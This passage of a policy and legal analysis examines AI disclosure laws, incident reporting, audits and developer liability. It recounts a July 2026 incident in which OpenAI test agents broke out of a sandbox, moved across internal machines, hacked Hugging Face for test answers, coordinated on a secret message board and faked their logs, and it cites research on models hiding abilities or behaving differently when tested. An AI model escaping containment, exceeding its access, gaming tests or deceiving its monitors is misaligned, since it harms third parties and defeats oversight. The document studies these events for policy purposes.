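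In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the design of SB 53. Lawmakers who act too early may entrench bad rules, and those who wait may leave people exposed, so the law has companies produce evidence for later rules. Ziosi and colleagues expect government bodies to verify what companies claim. California has so far done more to rely on those claims than to check them, and the study concludes that the state must strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and make sure it hears about serious incidents.

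Independent scores give a rough baseline for disclosure. In December 2025, researchers at Stanford and other universities published the latest Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates how much developers reveal about their data, models and use. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored 14. SB 53 was not yet in force, and the index covers many subjects besides catastrophic risk. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to the law's subject but grades safety practices as well as openness. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the safety index found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development near certain danger points. A disclosure law permits such changes as long as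 the company publishes them.

The state's main enforcement effort started with a hacking incident. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The complaint's caption cites the state's unfair competition and nuisance laws, which are much older than SB 53. Unfair competition law lets the state rely on violations of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case.

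### The July 2026 incident

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The only way out was an internal service that fetched software packages. According to KQED, the agents were not told to leave the sandbox. They found an unknown flaw in the package service, gained higher privileges and moved between machines on OpenAI's research network until they reached one with internet access. They reasoned that Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, might hold the answers to their test, and broke into its systems using stolen credentials and other methods.

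*How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and went to the police before it knew whose agents were responsible. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16. On July 21, OpenAI revealed that its own models had done it, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

No reporting law clearly required either announcement. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) tested the incident against the definition of a critical safety incident that California, New York and Illinois share. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, so losing control of the agents would not count by itself in any of the three states. The damage was also far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe, and California does not count a fall in a company's share value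 toward that threshold, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

The fourth category concerns models that deceive their developer. It has three elements, all of them open to dispute here:

- *Deception to subvert controls or monitoring.* In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing, or had simply used every available means to solve the task.
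- *Outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.* KQED reported that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena's reading is more persuasive. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking inside a sandbox, and nobody had designed it to elicit an attack on a real company.
- *Materially increased catastrophic risk.* Arnold and Llerena thought this the hardest element to satisfy, because the incident injured nobody and cost little. One could answer that a swarm of agents escaping an AI company and hacking another tells us a good deal about the risk of worse attacks.

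On August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. Sixteen days later, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, published an investigation. They found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Both findings bear directly on deception and might have changed the state's conclusion, but they were not public when the state reached it.

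The proposed FRONTIER Act would have settled whether the incident had to be reported, because it does not require an injury. But its 72-hour deadline could help only once the developer had noticed something. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI said it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. Illinois will also accept reports from the public, which could help when the victim notices first, but it keeps the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

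Even a mandatory report might not have contained much. The Illinois General Assembly requires a report to give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" describing it. Arnold and Llerena list what outsiders needed to know, including how strong the sandbox was, how OpenAI detected the breach and whether it had seen anything similar. The table shows who revealed the main facts.

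| Fact | How it came out | When |
|---|---|---|
| An autonomous agent had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced it | July 16 |
| The agents belonged to OpenAI | OpenAI announced it | July 21 |
| About 1,200 agents used a secret message board, and about 700 joined the attack | METR and Redwood investigated with OpenAI's permission | August 26 |
| An OpenAI team had seen an agent using a message board in late May | The same investigation | August 26 |
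| OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in May | Reuters reported it | September |
| OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI admitted it to the attorney general, who put it in the complaint | November 16 |

The public learned most of this from voluntary disclosure, within limits that OpenAI set, and none of it from a report that a frontier AI law required. OpenAI had METR and Redwood examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although staff had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. In *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, Jackson and Ford (2026) found these limits more frightening than the attack. OpenAI published its own findings the same day. In *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, Sabin (2026)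 reported that those findings included missed warnings. In *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, however, Forlini (2026) listed matters that the company still had not disclosed.

The figure of more than 80 incidents is the best evidence here that legal compulsion can bring out information. The lawsuit made it public, but Bonta had obtained it with his investigative powers before he sued. He alleges that OpenAI otherwise answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. If so, getting information from the company will be harder than the subpoena power suggests on paper, though discovery may still produce what the investigation did not. This is one side's account of a dispute that no court has decided.

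Other companies' silence turned out to be weak evidence that they had had no incidents. In the week of OpenAI's announcement, KQED noted that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had disclosed no containment failures, but warned that this didn't prove they had had none. Meta and Anthropic disclosed breakouts within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. None of the breakouts triggered SB 53. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, from the nonprofits' November lawsuit against five developers, lists later incidents, including access to an Australian government health database and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

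Some incidents were discovered because outsiders were running the tests. On July 29 the security firm Irregular told OpenAI that a misconfigured test had given its models internet access. OpenAI later explained that the test's fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. OpenAI might not have learned of the error from its own monitoring, because the test was running at another company.

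In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services counters that the law was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, and too many trivial reports could indeed make the serious ones hard to find. Arnold and Llerena would require reports more readily when they take less work to write. Since the first report is only a few lines long, the law can require one for any unexpected event that reveals a dangerous ability or a security failure, and keep the narrow definitions for longer reports. That seems right, because under the present definition officials must know how an incident bears on catastrophic risk before anyone is required to report it to them.

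### Automated driving

Cars are the closest comparison, because both reports and lawsuits have produced information about the same technology. Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has ordered companies to report certain crashes in which an automated driving or driver assistance system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. For driverless vehicles, companies must report even many crashes without injuries. The agency publishes the data by company, whereas California will publish only anonymized totals about AI incidents. NHTSA also uses the data in investigations, such as one it opened in October 2024 into about 2.4 million Teslas after four reported crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or dust.

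The order lets companies mark three items as confidential: the software version, whether the system was operating where it was designed to, and the written description of the crash. For years Tesla routinely withheld all three, while Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, made its descriptions public. Readers could count Tesla's crashes but not learn how they had happened. *The Washington Post* sued the agency for the withheld details, and in 2025 Tesla asked the court to keep them secret.

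When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot system in 2024, it found that Tesla did not know about every crash, so the count was incomplete. Tesla mostly received data when an airbag or similar device had gone off, and airbags deploy in only about 18 percent of police-reported crashes. OpenAI similarly failed to notice its own agents. Companies can report only what their monitoring detects, so a company with poor monitoring will look safer than it is.

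Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, knew that one of its taxis had dragged a pedestrian but left this out of its written reports to NHTSA. In San Francisco in October 2023, another car struck the woman and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the curb with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. At meetings with officials the next day, Cruise employees tried to play a video of the dragging. Lawyers whom Cruise later hired to investigate found that a poor internet connection had disrupted some of the showings and that nobody mentioned the dragging aloud.

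Officials found out within weeks, and California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month. NHTSA fined the company $1.5 million in 2024. Cruise also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay $500,000. The fines were small for a company backed by General Motors, but losing the permits took its driverless cars off California's roads. In this case the truth came out through the reporting system, and the pedestrian's claim added little information because it was settled privately.

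The falsehood was unusually easy to catch because the crash happened on a public street, a victim survived, emergency workers had to free her, and the car's cameras recorded the whole event. A failed safety test at an AI company, by contrast, may leave no evidence outside the company's own files.

Lawsuits can uncover missing records, as *Benavides v. Tesla* shows. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. The plaintiffs asked Tesla for the car's recorded data, and the company said it could not find the key file. Their expert then recovered data from the car's computer and showed that the car had sent the file to Tesla within minutes of the crash. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose.

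The recovered data let the plaintiffs reconstruct what the car had detected before the impact. They argued that Tesla's system had marked the road as unsuitable for automatic steering but that it kept steering anyway. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, most of it punitive damages.

The crash predates the federal order, so nobody can say what Tesla would have reported about it. But the order does not require this kind of reconstruction, and Tesla would probably have redacted the description. The trial produced more detail than the order's reports do, but only about one car, and the jury heard the evidence more than six years after the crash. Reports under the order cover the whole industry and arrive within days or weeks, so neither source could have replaced the other. Lawmakers writing reporting rules for AI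 should require a short account of the cause and limit redaction of it, because that is what readers of the driving data missed most.

### An audit experiment in Gujarat

An auditor might catch a false report that outsiders would miss, but in Illinois the auditor will work for the developer. A large experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat compared this arrangement with an alternative.

Gujarat required certain factories to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator and 473 factories over two years. A random group of 233 factories came under a new system, and the rest went on choosing and paying their own auditors. The new system made several changes:

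1. The researchers assigned auditors to factories at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, so a factory could not reward a favorable report.
3. Independent engineers repeated a random 20 percent of the measurements, and the auditors knew that they might.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings proved accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but independent engineers who measured the same smokestacks found that 59 percent did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the standard. The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, and the worst polluters made most of the reduction.

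The study assigned factories to the reform at random, so it is strong evidence that the reform worked in Gujarat. It is weaker evidence about which part of the reform mattered, because the factories got all the changes together. A legislature that copied only the random assignment of auditors might see less improvement. Gujarat adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act hope competition will improve verification. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, expects that licensed verifiers competing for clients will build track records and so have "a consequent incentive for excellence". The old system in Gujarat also had competing auditors, and the state could disqualify them, but factories picked the ones that gave them good readings. One helpful difference is that AI developers, unlike small dye and textile factories, have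 reputations with large customers and investors, who may not believe a verifier known for being lenient. The threat of losing a license helps only if somebody checks the verifier's work.

A regulator could do that for AI by having a second team repeat a random sample of the auditor's checks. Random assignment is harder, because few organizations can audit a frontier developer. If only three qualify and one has a conflict of interest, the regulator can pick at random from only two. Central payment doesn't depend on having many auditors and would be the easiest part to copy, since the state could charge each developer a fee and pay the auditor itself.

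The Gujarat auditors also had a simple job. They measured a physical quantity and compared it with a legal limit, and another engineer with the same equipment could repeat the measurement that week. No statute limits how much help a model may give with a biological weapon. Better incentives would make an AI auditor report its findings more honestly, but they would not improve its methods of measurement.

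### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In autumn 2026, two developers gave outsiders more access than any American law requires. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six METR employees would have access similar to its own staff's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that it had agreements with METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which test models for dangerous behavior, and with Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings.

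| | Access | Who chose them | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| **METR at Anthropic** | Six people, with access like that of employees | Anthropic | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| **Four assessors at OpenAI** | Within a scope agreed with each | OpenAI | They publish independently; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| **METR and Redwood on the July incident** | 18 days of activity, leaving out safeguards and the company's response | OpenAI | They published in August 2026 |
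| **Illinois auditors, from 2028** | Materials reasonably necessary to check compliance | The developer | The developer publishes a redacted copy within 30 days |

METR's arrangement with Anthropic appears to give the most access. An evaluator who can read internal discussions may find a problem that no agreed scope would have included. In the July incident, the investigators had to leave out what OpenAI knew and how it had reacted, which employee-like access could reveal. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

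At OpenAI, what an assessor can find depends heavily on the scope of the assessment. An assessor asked to study whether a model's written reasoning is honest might never see the incident log. But four organizations with different methods may notice things that one would miss. OpenAI's power to redact "confidential information" could be broad, because almost anything unpublished inside a company is confidential. Delays can also matter when a company releases new models every few months, because the model may have been replaced by the time a finding is published.

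The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's power. Bank examiners are public officials, the bank cannot send them away, and their agency can order it to change its practices. METR has no such authority and is there because Anthropic agreed to it. However, METR may publish its findings, while bank examiners normally have to keep theirs confidential, and this matters a lot if the purpose is to inform the public.

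None of these organizations was assigned its work at random. METR has long said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, which removes the clearest conflict found in Gujarat. It still depends on developers for access, and if it embarrassed one of them, the others might not invite it back. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so OpenAI's main rival partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors. This conflict could make an assessor too harsh as easily as too soft. The Illinois rule on financial interests wouldn't cover it, because the rule applies only to ties between an auditor and the developer it audits.

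If METR is allowed to ask both companies the same questions, its presence at both could make their reports easier to compare than any two documents filed under SB 53. A law could make these arrangements permanent by guaranteeing access and the right to publish, and by letting someone other than the developer decide who gets them.

### What an auditor cannot yet establish

Even an auditor with full access can establish more about a developer's records than about its model. The law firm Cooley expects AI audits to verify "the actual effectiveness of risk mitigation measures", but much of that verification is beyond current methods.

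One difficulty is that tests can miss rare failures. Suppose an auditor runs 10,000 test conversations and the model never gives dangerous help. If the true failure rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failure would be (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The auditor can therefore be fairly confident only that the rate is below 3 in 10,000, which would still allow about 15,000 failures in 50 million real conversations. Even this conclusion assumes that the test conversations resemble real ones, but people who attack a model look for cases that testers missed.

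A test can also show that a model is able to do a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because a model that fails might have succeeded with a better prompt or better tools. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues trained models to hide an ability unless a password appeared. A little further training on good examples often brought the ability back. An auditor could use the same method on a frontier model, but would need permission to train it, and the Illinois act guarantees access only to "materials".

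A model may also behave differently because it recognizes a test. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, found evidence that models secretly broke rules less often when they were aware of being evaluated. A clean result alone therefore can't show whether a model is safe or only recognized the test.

An auditor also can't say how safe is safe enough, because the profession has no agreed standard. King compares a compliance audit to a professor's quick check that an essay is complete and on topic, and an adequacy assessment to the slow work of judging its argument. Assessing adequacy is somewhat harder than this comparison suggests. Professors have many essays to compare and broadly agree on what a good one looks like, but nobody has seen enough catastrophes caused by AI to know which frameworks prevent them.

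A more basic problem is that auditors rely on logs, and in the July incident OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their own logs. A financial auditor who suspects the books can ask the bank for its records of the same payments. An AI auditor needs a similar independent record, such as a second set of logs on machines the agents cannot reach. METR and Redwood found the false entries, but they started looking only after another company had noticed the break-in.

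## How published safety information affects a developer's liability

Once a developer publishes a framework or a summary of its test results, both the people it injures and its own lawyers can quote the document in court. Judges have rarely had to decide how much weight a frontier AI framework carries as evidence. But they have long experience with company safety manuals, product warnings and statutory reports, and the rules for those would apply to AI wherever there is no liability shield.

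### A framework as evidence of reasonable care

In a negligence case, the jury decides whether the company took reasonable care, and it can consider the industry's usual practice. If five developers promise in published frameworks to test whether each model can help with biological weapons, and a sixth releases a model untested, a plaintiff suing the sixth can cite those frameworks as evidence that it did not take reasonable care. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards, such as the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, already have legal force in this way.

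Following common industry practice may not protect a developer from liability. Kierans and colleagues cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat at fault for lost cargo because it had no working radio receiver. Going without one was common practice, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo. A jury could likewise find that a cheap safety test was necessary even if no developer ran it.

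The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describe frontier AI frameworks as "an industry best practice". They also state that safety will depend partly on developers taking "due care" in proportion to the foreseeable risks. Findings create no duty, but plaintiffs can cite them to show what careful developers do. The Illinois act does not include any findings.

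A company's own rules can also count against it. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), a case about a collision with a police car, California's Supreme Court held that a jury could consider the police department's own driving rules. New York gives defendants more protection. In *Gilson v. Metropolitan Opera* (2005), a patron fell on another in the dark, and the opera's rules had called for an usher to escort the patron who fell. The state's highest court held that breaking an internal rule is no evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than reasonable care. A developer in New York could argue that its framework also demands more than reasonable care, but its argument would be weaker than the opera's because, from 2027, the RAISE Act will require large developers to follow their frameworks, so failing to follow one will also violate a statute.

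Even if a developer admits that it broke a published safety commitment, a plaintiff may lose without proof that the breach caused the harm. Suppose a developer's framework promises that two engineers will review every change to an agent's network permissions. The developer approves a flawed change after only one review, and the agent erases a university's admissions records. The university must still show that a second engineer would probably have noticed the flaw. If second reviewers caught only 3 of the last 40 such flaws, according to the developer's logs, the university will probably lose on this point.

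### Using a breach when only the state can seek penalties

In California, New York and Illinois, only the attorney general can sue for penalties when a developer makes a false statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. The New York and Illinois statutes also expressly rule out any private right of action. The law firm Wilson Sonsini points out that California's statute does not.

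An injured person can still bring an ordinary injury suit and use the violation as evidence. Each act preserves existing rights and remedies and adds its duties to those under other law. Similarly, patients can't sue under federal health privacy law, but in *Byrne v. Avery Center* (2014) Connecticut's Supreme Court let a patient use that law's rules to help show what care her clinic owed her. The clinic had mailed her records to a court, where a former partner of hers read them.

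How much violating a statute proves depends on the state. California presumes that a defendant was negligent if the defendant violated a statute, the violation caused the injury, the statute was meant to prevent that kind of injury, and the victim belonged to the group it was meant to protect. New York courts treat the violation of a specific statutory duty as negligence in itself. In Illinois, violating a safety statute is evidence of negligence that the defendant can rebut.

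These rules will rarely help someone harmed by a chatbot. The frontier AI laws concern catastrophes, and a judge may well decide that lawmakers did not have individual suicides in mind.

It is also hard to prove that a missing report caused an injury. In *Stengel v. Medtronic* (2013), a federal appeals court let a man whose pain pump had left him paralyzed argue that the manufacturer should have reported earlier problems to the Food and Drug Administration. Arizona's Supreme Court rejected this kind of claim in another pain pump case in 2018, partly because the agency did not have to share such reports with patients. AI incident reports are confidential, so a victim would have to show that officials would have acted on the report in time.

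The New York State Legislature also preserved a developer's right to argue that another "person, entity, or factor" was responsible for the harm. A developer might cite the model's own unpredictable behavior as such a factor, although a court need not accept this.

Private plaintiffs can also sue under California's Unfair Competition Law over unlawful business practices, including breaches of some statutes that give them no right to sue. The state's Supreme Court allowed this in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013), even though Congress had repealed the private right to sue under the banking law involved. The plaintiff must have lost money or property, and can obtain a court order and restitution but not damages or civil penalties. Such a plaintiff might ask a judge to make a developer publish a missing risk summary. The developer would reply that SB 53 leaves enforcement to the Attorney General,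 and it is unclear who would win.

### False and misleading reports

A developer can face more kinds of lawsuit for publishing a false report than for failing to publish one. For a large company, older laws on deception pose a greater risk than the state AI laws, which pose a modest one. While SB 53 was before the legislature, lawmakers exempted reasonable statements made in good faith and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly analysis.

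Consumer protection law can apply to statements that don't look like advertising. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), California's Supreme Court held that Nike's public defense of conditions in its suppliers' factories was commercial speech, so a California resident could sue over statements he said were false. A safety report might count as commercial speech for the same reason. Specific statements carry more risk than general ones like "Safety is our priority," which are usually too vague to sue over. A plaintiff can check a claim that a model refused 99 percent of requests for help with explosives. In New York, private plaintiffs can sue over deceptive practices, but only the attorney general can sue over unfair or abusive ones, according to the law firm Hinshaw's *Governor Hochul Signs Chapter Amendment*.

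States already use these laws against OpenAI. In June 2026 the Florida Department of Legal Affairs sued the company for public nuisance and for violating Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. It also wants to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting how safe ChatGPT is. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, and the request was still pending in mid-November. After that filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until they had more safeguards. Eight other states sued the company in October, seeking penalties and an order barring it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that those models share human values.

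Investors can also sue over false reports. Under the main federal antifraud rule, they must show that the company misled them knowingly or recklessly about something important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that pure silence does not violate the part of the rule on misleading statements, but that a half-truth can. A developer that publishes only its good test results may therefore have misled its shareholders, even though publishing no results at all would not have violated that part of the rule.

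The rules are stricter for a registration statement, the document a company files before it sells shares to the public. Buyers can sue the company over an important misstatement in it without proving intent to deceive. Even a warning can mislead if it presents something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, over this kind of warning. Alphabet had referred investors to its general warnings about security after it discovered a privacy flaw in the Google+ social network. A developer takes the same risk if it tells investors that its agents might escape a test environment when some already have. Any damages would go to shareholders, not to a company whose network the agents had broken into.

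### Warnings and compliance as a defense

Honest reports can help the developer that publishes them. A user who ignored a clear warning has a weak claim for failure to warn, and a report with a publication date shows that the company did not hide the danger.

But a warning has to reach the person at risk. A sentence on page 140 of a system card is unlikely to count as a warning to a teenager using a chatbot, and a business hacked by an AI agent has usually received no warning. Many courts also hold that a warning doesn't excuse a danger that a reasonable design change would have removed.

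*Wyeth v. Levine* (2009) shows that a manufacturer can be liable for a harm it warned about, even when a regulator has approved the warning. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the drug Phenergan. The label, which the Food and Drug Administration had approved, warned that gangrene could follow if the drug entered an artery, but it did not tell clinicians to avoid the riskier injection method that the clinic had used. The Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against the manufacturer.

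Complying with a safety statute is generally evidence of care but rarely a complete defense, because courts treat such statutes as minimums. The strength of this evidence depends on what the statute requires. A car that passes a federal crash test has met a standard the government set, whereas a developer complies with SB 53 by publishing and following a framework it designed itself. Its compliance is therefore better evidence of the company's consistency than of the model's safety. A favorable Illinois audit would be good evidence against a claim that the developer broke its promises, but much less useful against a claim that the promises were too weak.

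The rules of evidence give some protection to developers that fix a problem after an accident. In federal court, a plaintiff can't use the fix to prove negligence or a defect. California's courts apply the same rule to negligence, but since *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) they have not applied it to strict liability claims against manufacturers. The protection usually covers only the fix, so a plaintiff may still be able to use a published account of what went wrong as evidence.

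### Audit reports and auditors' papers in a lawsuit

The state laws exempt several kinds of document from public records requests, so an agency can refuse to give them to a journalist or a rival company. The exemptions don't prevent a plaintiff from demanding the same documents from the developer in discovery.

Lawmakers who want to block discovery have to say so in the statute, as Illinois did in its Medical Studies Act. That act makes hospitals' internal reviews of patient care privileged and keeps them out of both discovery and trial. The Illinois act on AI has no such clause, and neither do the California and New York laws.

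| Document | Can an agency refuse a public records request? | Can a plaintiff seek it in discovery? |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted audit report (Illinois) | The developer must publish it anyway | No need |
| Unredacted audit report (Illinois) | Yes, if officials have a copy | Yes, from the developer |
| Auditor's notes and work papers (Illinois) | Yes, if officials have them | Yes, by subpoena to the auditor |
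| Critical safety incident reports (all three states) | Yes | Yes, from the developer |
| Summaries of risk from internal use (all three states) | Yes | Yes, from the developer |
| Employees' reports to the state (California and Illinois) | Yes | Possibly, though a judge may protect the employee's identity |

The unredacted audit report could be especially useful to a plaintiff, whose lawyers would otherwise need months to compile a list of the developer's violations from internal messages. The auditor's papers may contain less, because the developer can forbid the auditor to take notes or keep copies.

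A developer might object to handing over an audit by claiming a privilege for honest self-criticism, but in *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992) the Ninth Circuit refused to protect routine safety reviews conducted before an accident. The developer might also argue that the audit was prepared for litigation. Capital One made this argument about a security firm's report on its 2019 data breach, which it had commissioned through its lawyers. A federal court ordered the bank to hand over the report because it would have needed a similar one for business reasons anyway. An audit that a statute requires every year looks even less like preparation for a lawsuit. In Illinois, an accounting firm that audited a developer might have a better argument, because a state law protects what clients tell their accountants in confidence.

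A careful developer might therefore pay its lawyers to run a private practice audit before the official one. The lawyers' advice would normally stay privileged, but the underlying test results would not. A judge can also put the official report under a protective order, so the plaintiffs might read it years before the public does, and the public might never see it.

### The nonprofits' suit of November 2026

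On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in state court in San Francisco. The nonprofits relied almost entirely on information that the companies and the press had already made public.

The plaintiffs use California's Unfair Competition Law. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the five practices they call unlawful:

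- letting AI systems recursively improve themselves
- building AI that matches or surpasses people at most mental tasks
- deploying advanced models that could cause a catastrophe
- deploying models that break into other people's computers
- deploying models that their developers might lose control of

None of the five is a failure to publish safety information. The plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, meaning that it interferes with the community's health, safety or property.

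The introduction to the complaint, from the law firm Platkin LLP, quotes leaders at all five companies. Altman said in 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. Elon Musk compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", and a Google DeepMind paper mentioned harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". Mark Zuckerberg was milder, mentioning "many important concerns". The plaintiffs say that the defendants "are not wrong", whereas in most lawsuits the two sides disagree about the defendants' products.

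Another quotation comes from an amended registration statement, which securities law requires. In that document, filed on November 10, Anthropic warned that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might be too great for the entire insurance industry to underwrite. Such a warning helps protect a company from investors who later say that it hid the danger. Two days after the filing, the nonprofits used the warning as evidence that the company should stop.

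The plaintiffs cite news reports for the incidents, which include the July attack, an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library, and an agent that got around a paywall to reach Georgia's vote counts. They cite no critical safety incident reports for these events, and could not have obtained any from the state because such reports are confidential.

The plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new frontier models. To sue under the Unfair Competition Law, they must have lost money or property. They say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), so this part of their case is plausible.

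The remedy is much harder to obtain. California judges sometimes decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law to complex questions of economic policy that they think the legislature should decide. Whether the state's largest AI companies may keep building new models is surely such a question. The companies can also point out that the legislature considered catastrophic risk in 2025 and chose to require reports. A chief executive's guess about the end of the world is weak evidence that a particular model will injure someone, although the recent hacking incidents are stronger evidence.

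Bot Mutiny reports that no defendant had filed a response by November 13, and that no court had ruled. It also mentions a separate suit accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI development.

### Does admitting mistakes lead to more claims?

The nonprofits' suit shows that candid statements can attract a lawsuit, but one case can't show whether open companies face more claims overall. Kierans and colleagues think that thorough documentation reduces liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, attorneys and insurers agreed that good governance records can significantly reduce a company's exposure. These are informed opinions rather than counts of claims, and the best counts come from hospitals.

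In 2001 the University of Michigan Health System began a program of telling patients about medical errors, which it had fully adopted by 2003. When a patient is harmed, the hospital investigates and explains what it found. It apologizes and offers compensation if the care was unreasonable; otherwise, it says the care was reasonable and defends itself in court if necessary.

Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2010) compared the hospital's claims before and after the change, using records from 1995 to 2007.

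| Measure | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 | 4.52 | −36% |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 | 0.75 | −65% |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years | −30% |
| Average monthly liability costs, adjusted for patient volume | | | −59% |

The study had no comparison group, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan in its later years, so the whole decline can't be attributed to the program. The hospital also employed its doctors and insured itself, so it could make an offer without first persuading an outside insurer. Because it introduced apologies, investigations and compensation together, the effect of disclosure can't be separated from the rest. Some patients may have stayed out of court because they got a fair offer.

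Kachalia and colleagues (2018) addressed the first of these problems by comparing four Massachusetts hospitals that had similar programs with hospitals that had none. Trends in new claims and legal costs improved at some of the four, other outcomes did not change significantly, and liability did not get worse at any of them. This result is weaker than Michigan's but more believable, and it suggests that a hospital can admit its errors without a large increase in lawsuits.

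Many states have passed apology laws, which make it harder to use a doctor's apology as evidence, in the hope that patients who hear one will not sue. Benjamin McMichael, Larry Van Horn and Kip Viscusi (2019) found that these laws did not reduce malpractice risk, and that doctors who did not perform surgery became more likely to face a lawsuit. This is probably because an apology can alert patients to a mistake they would never have noticed, while surgical patients more often already know that something went wrong.

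Like the apologies, required AI reports could alert people who don't know that a model harmed them. The Michigan hospital spoke privately to one patient at a time and usually offered money if it was at fault. A transparency report is public, so people looking for a company to sue can read it, and it comes with no offer of money. To test whether the Michigan result holds for AI, a developer whose agents had broken into other organizations could tell each one what the agents did there, offer to pay for the damage, and count how many sued.

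## Whether disclosure duties discourage firms from looking for danger

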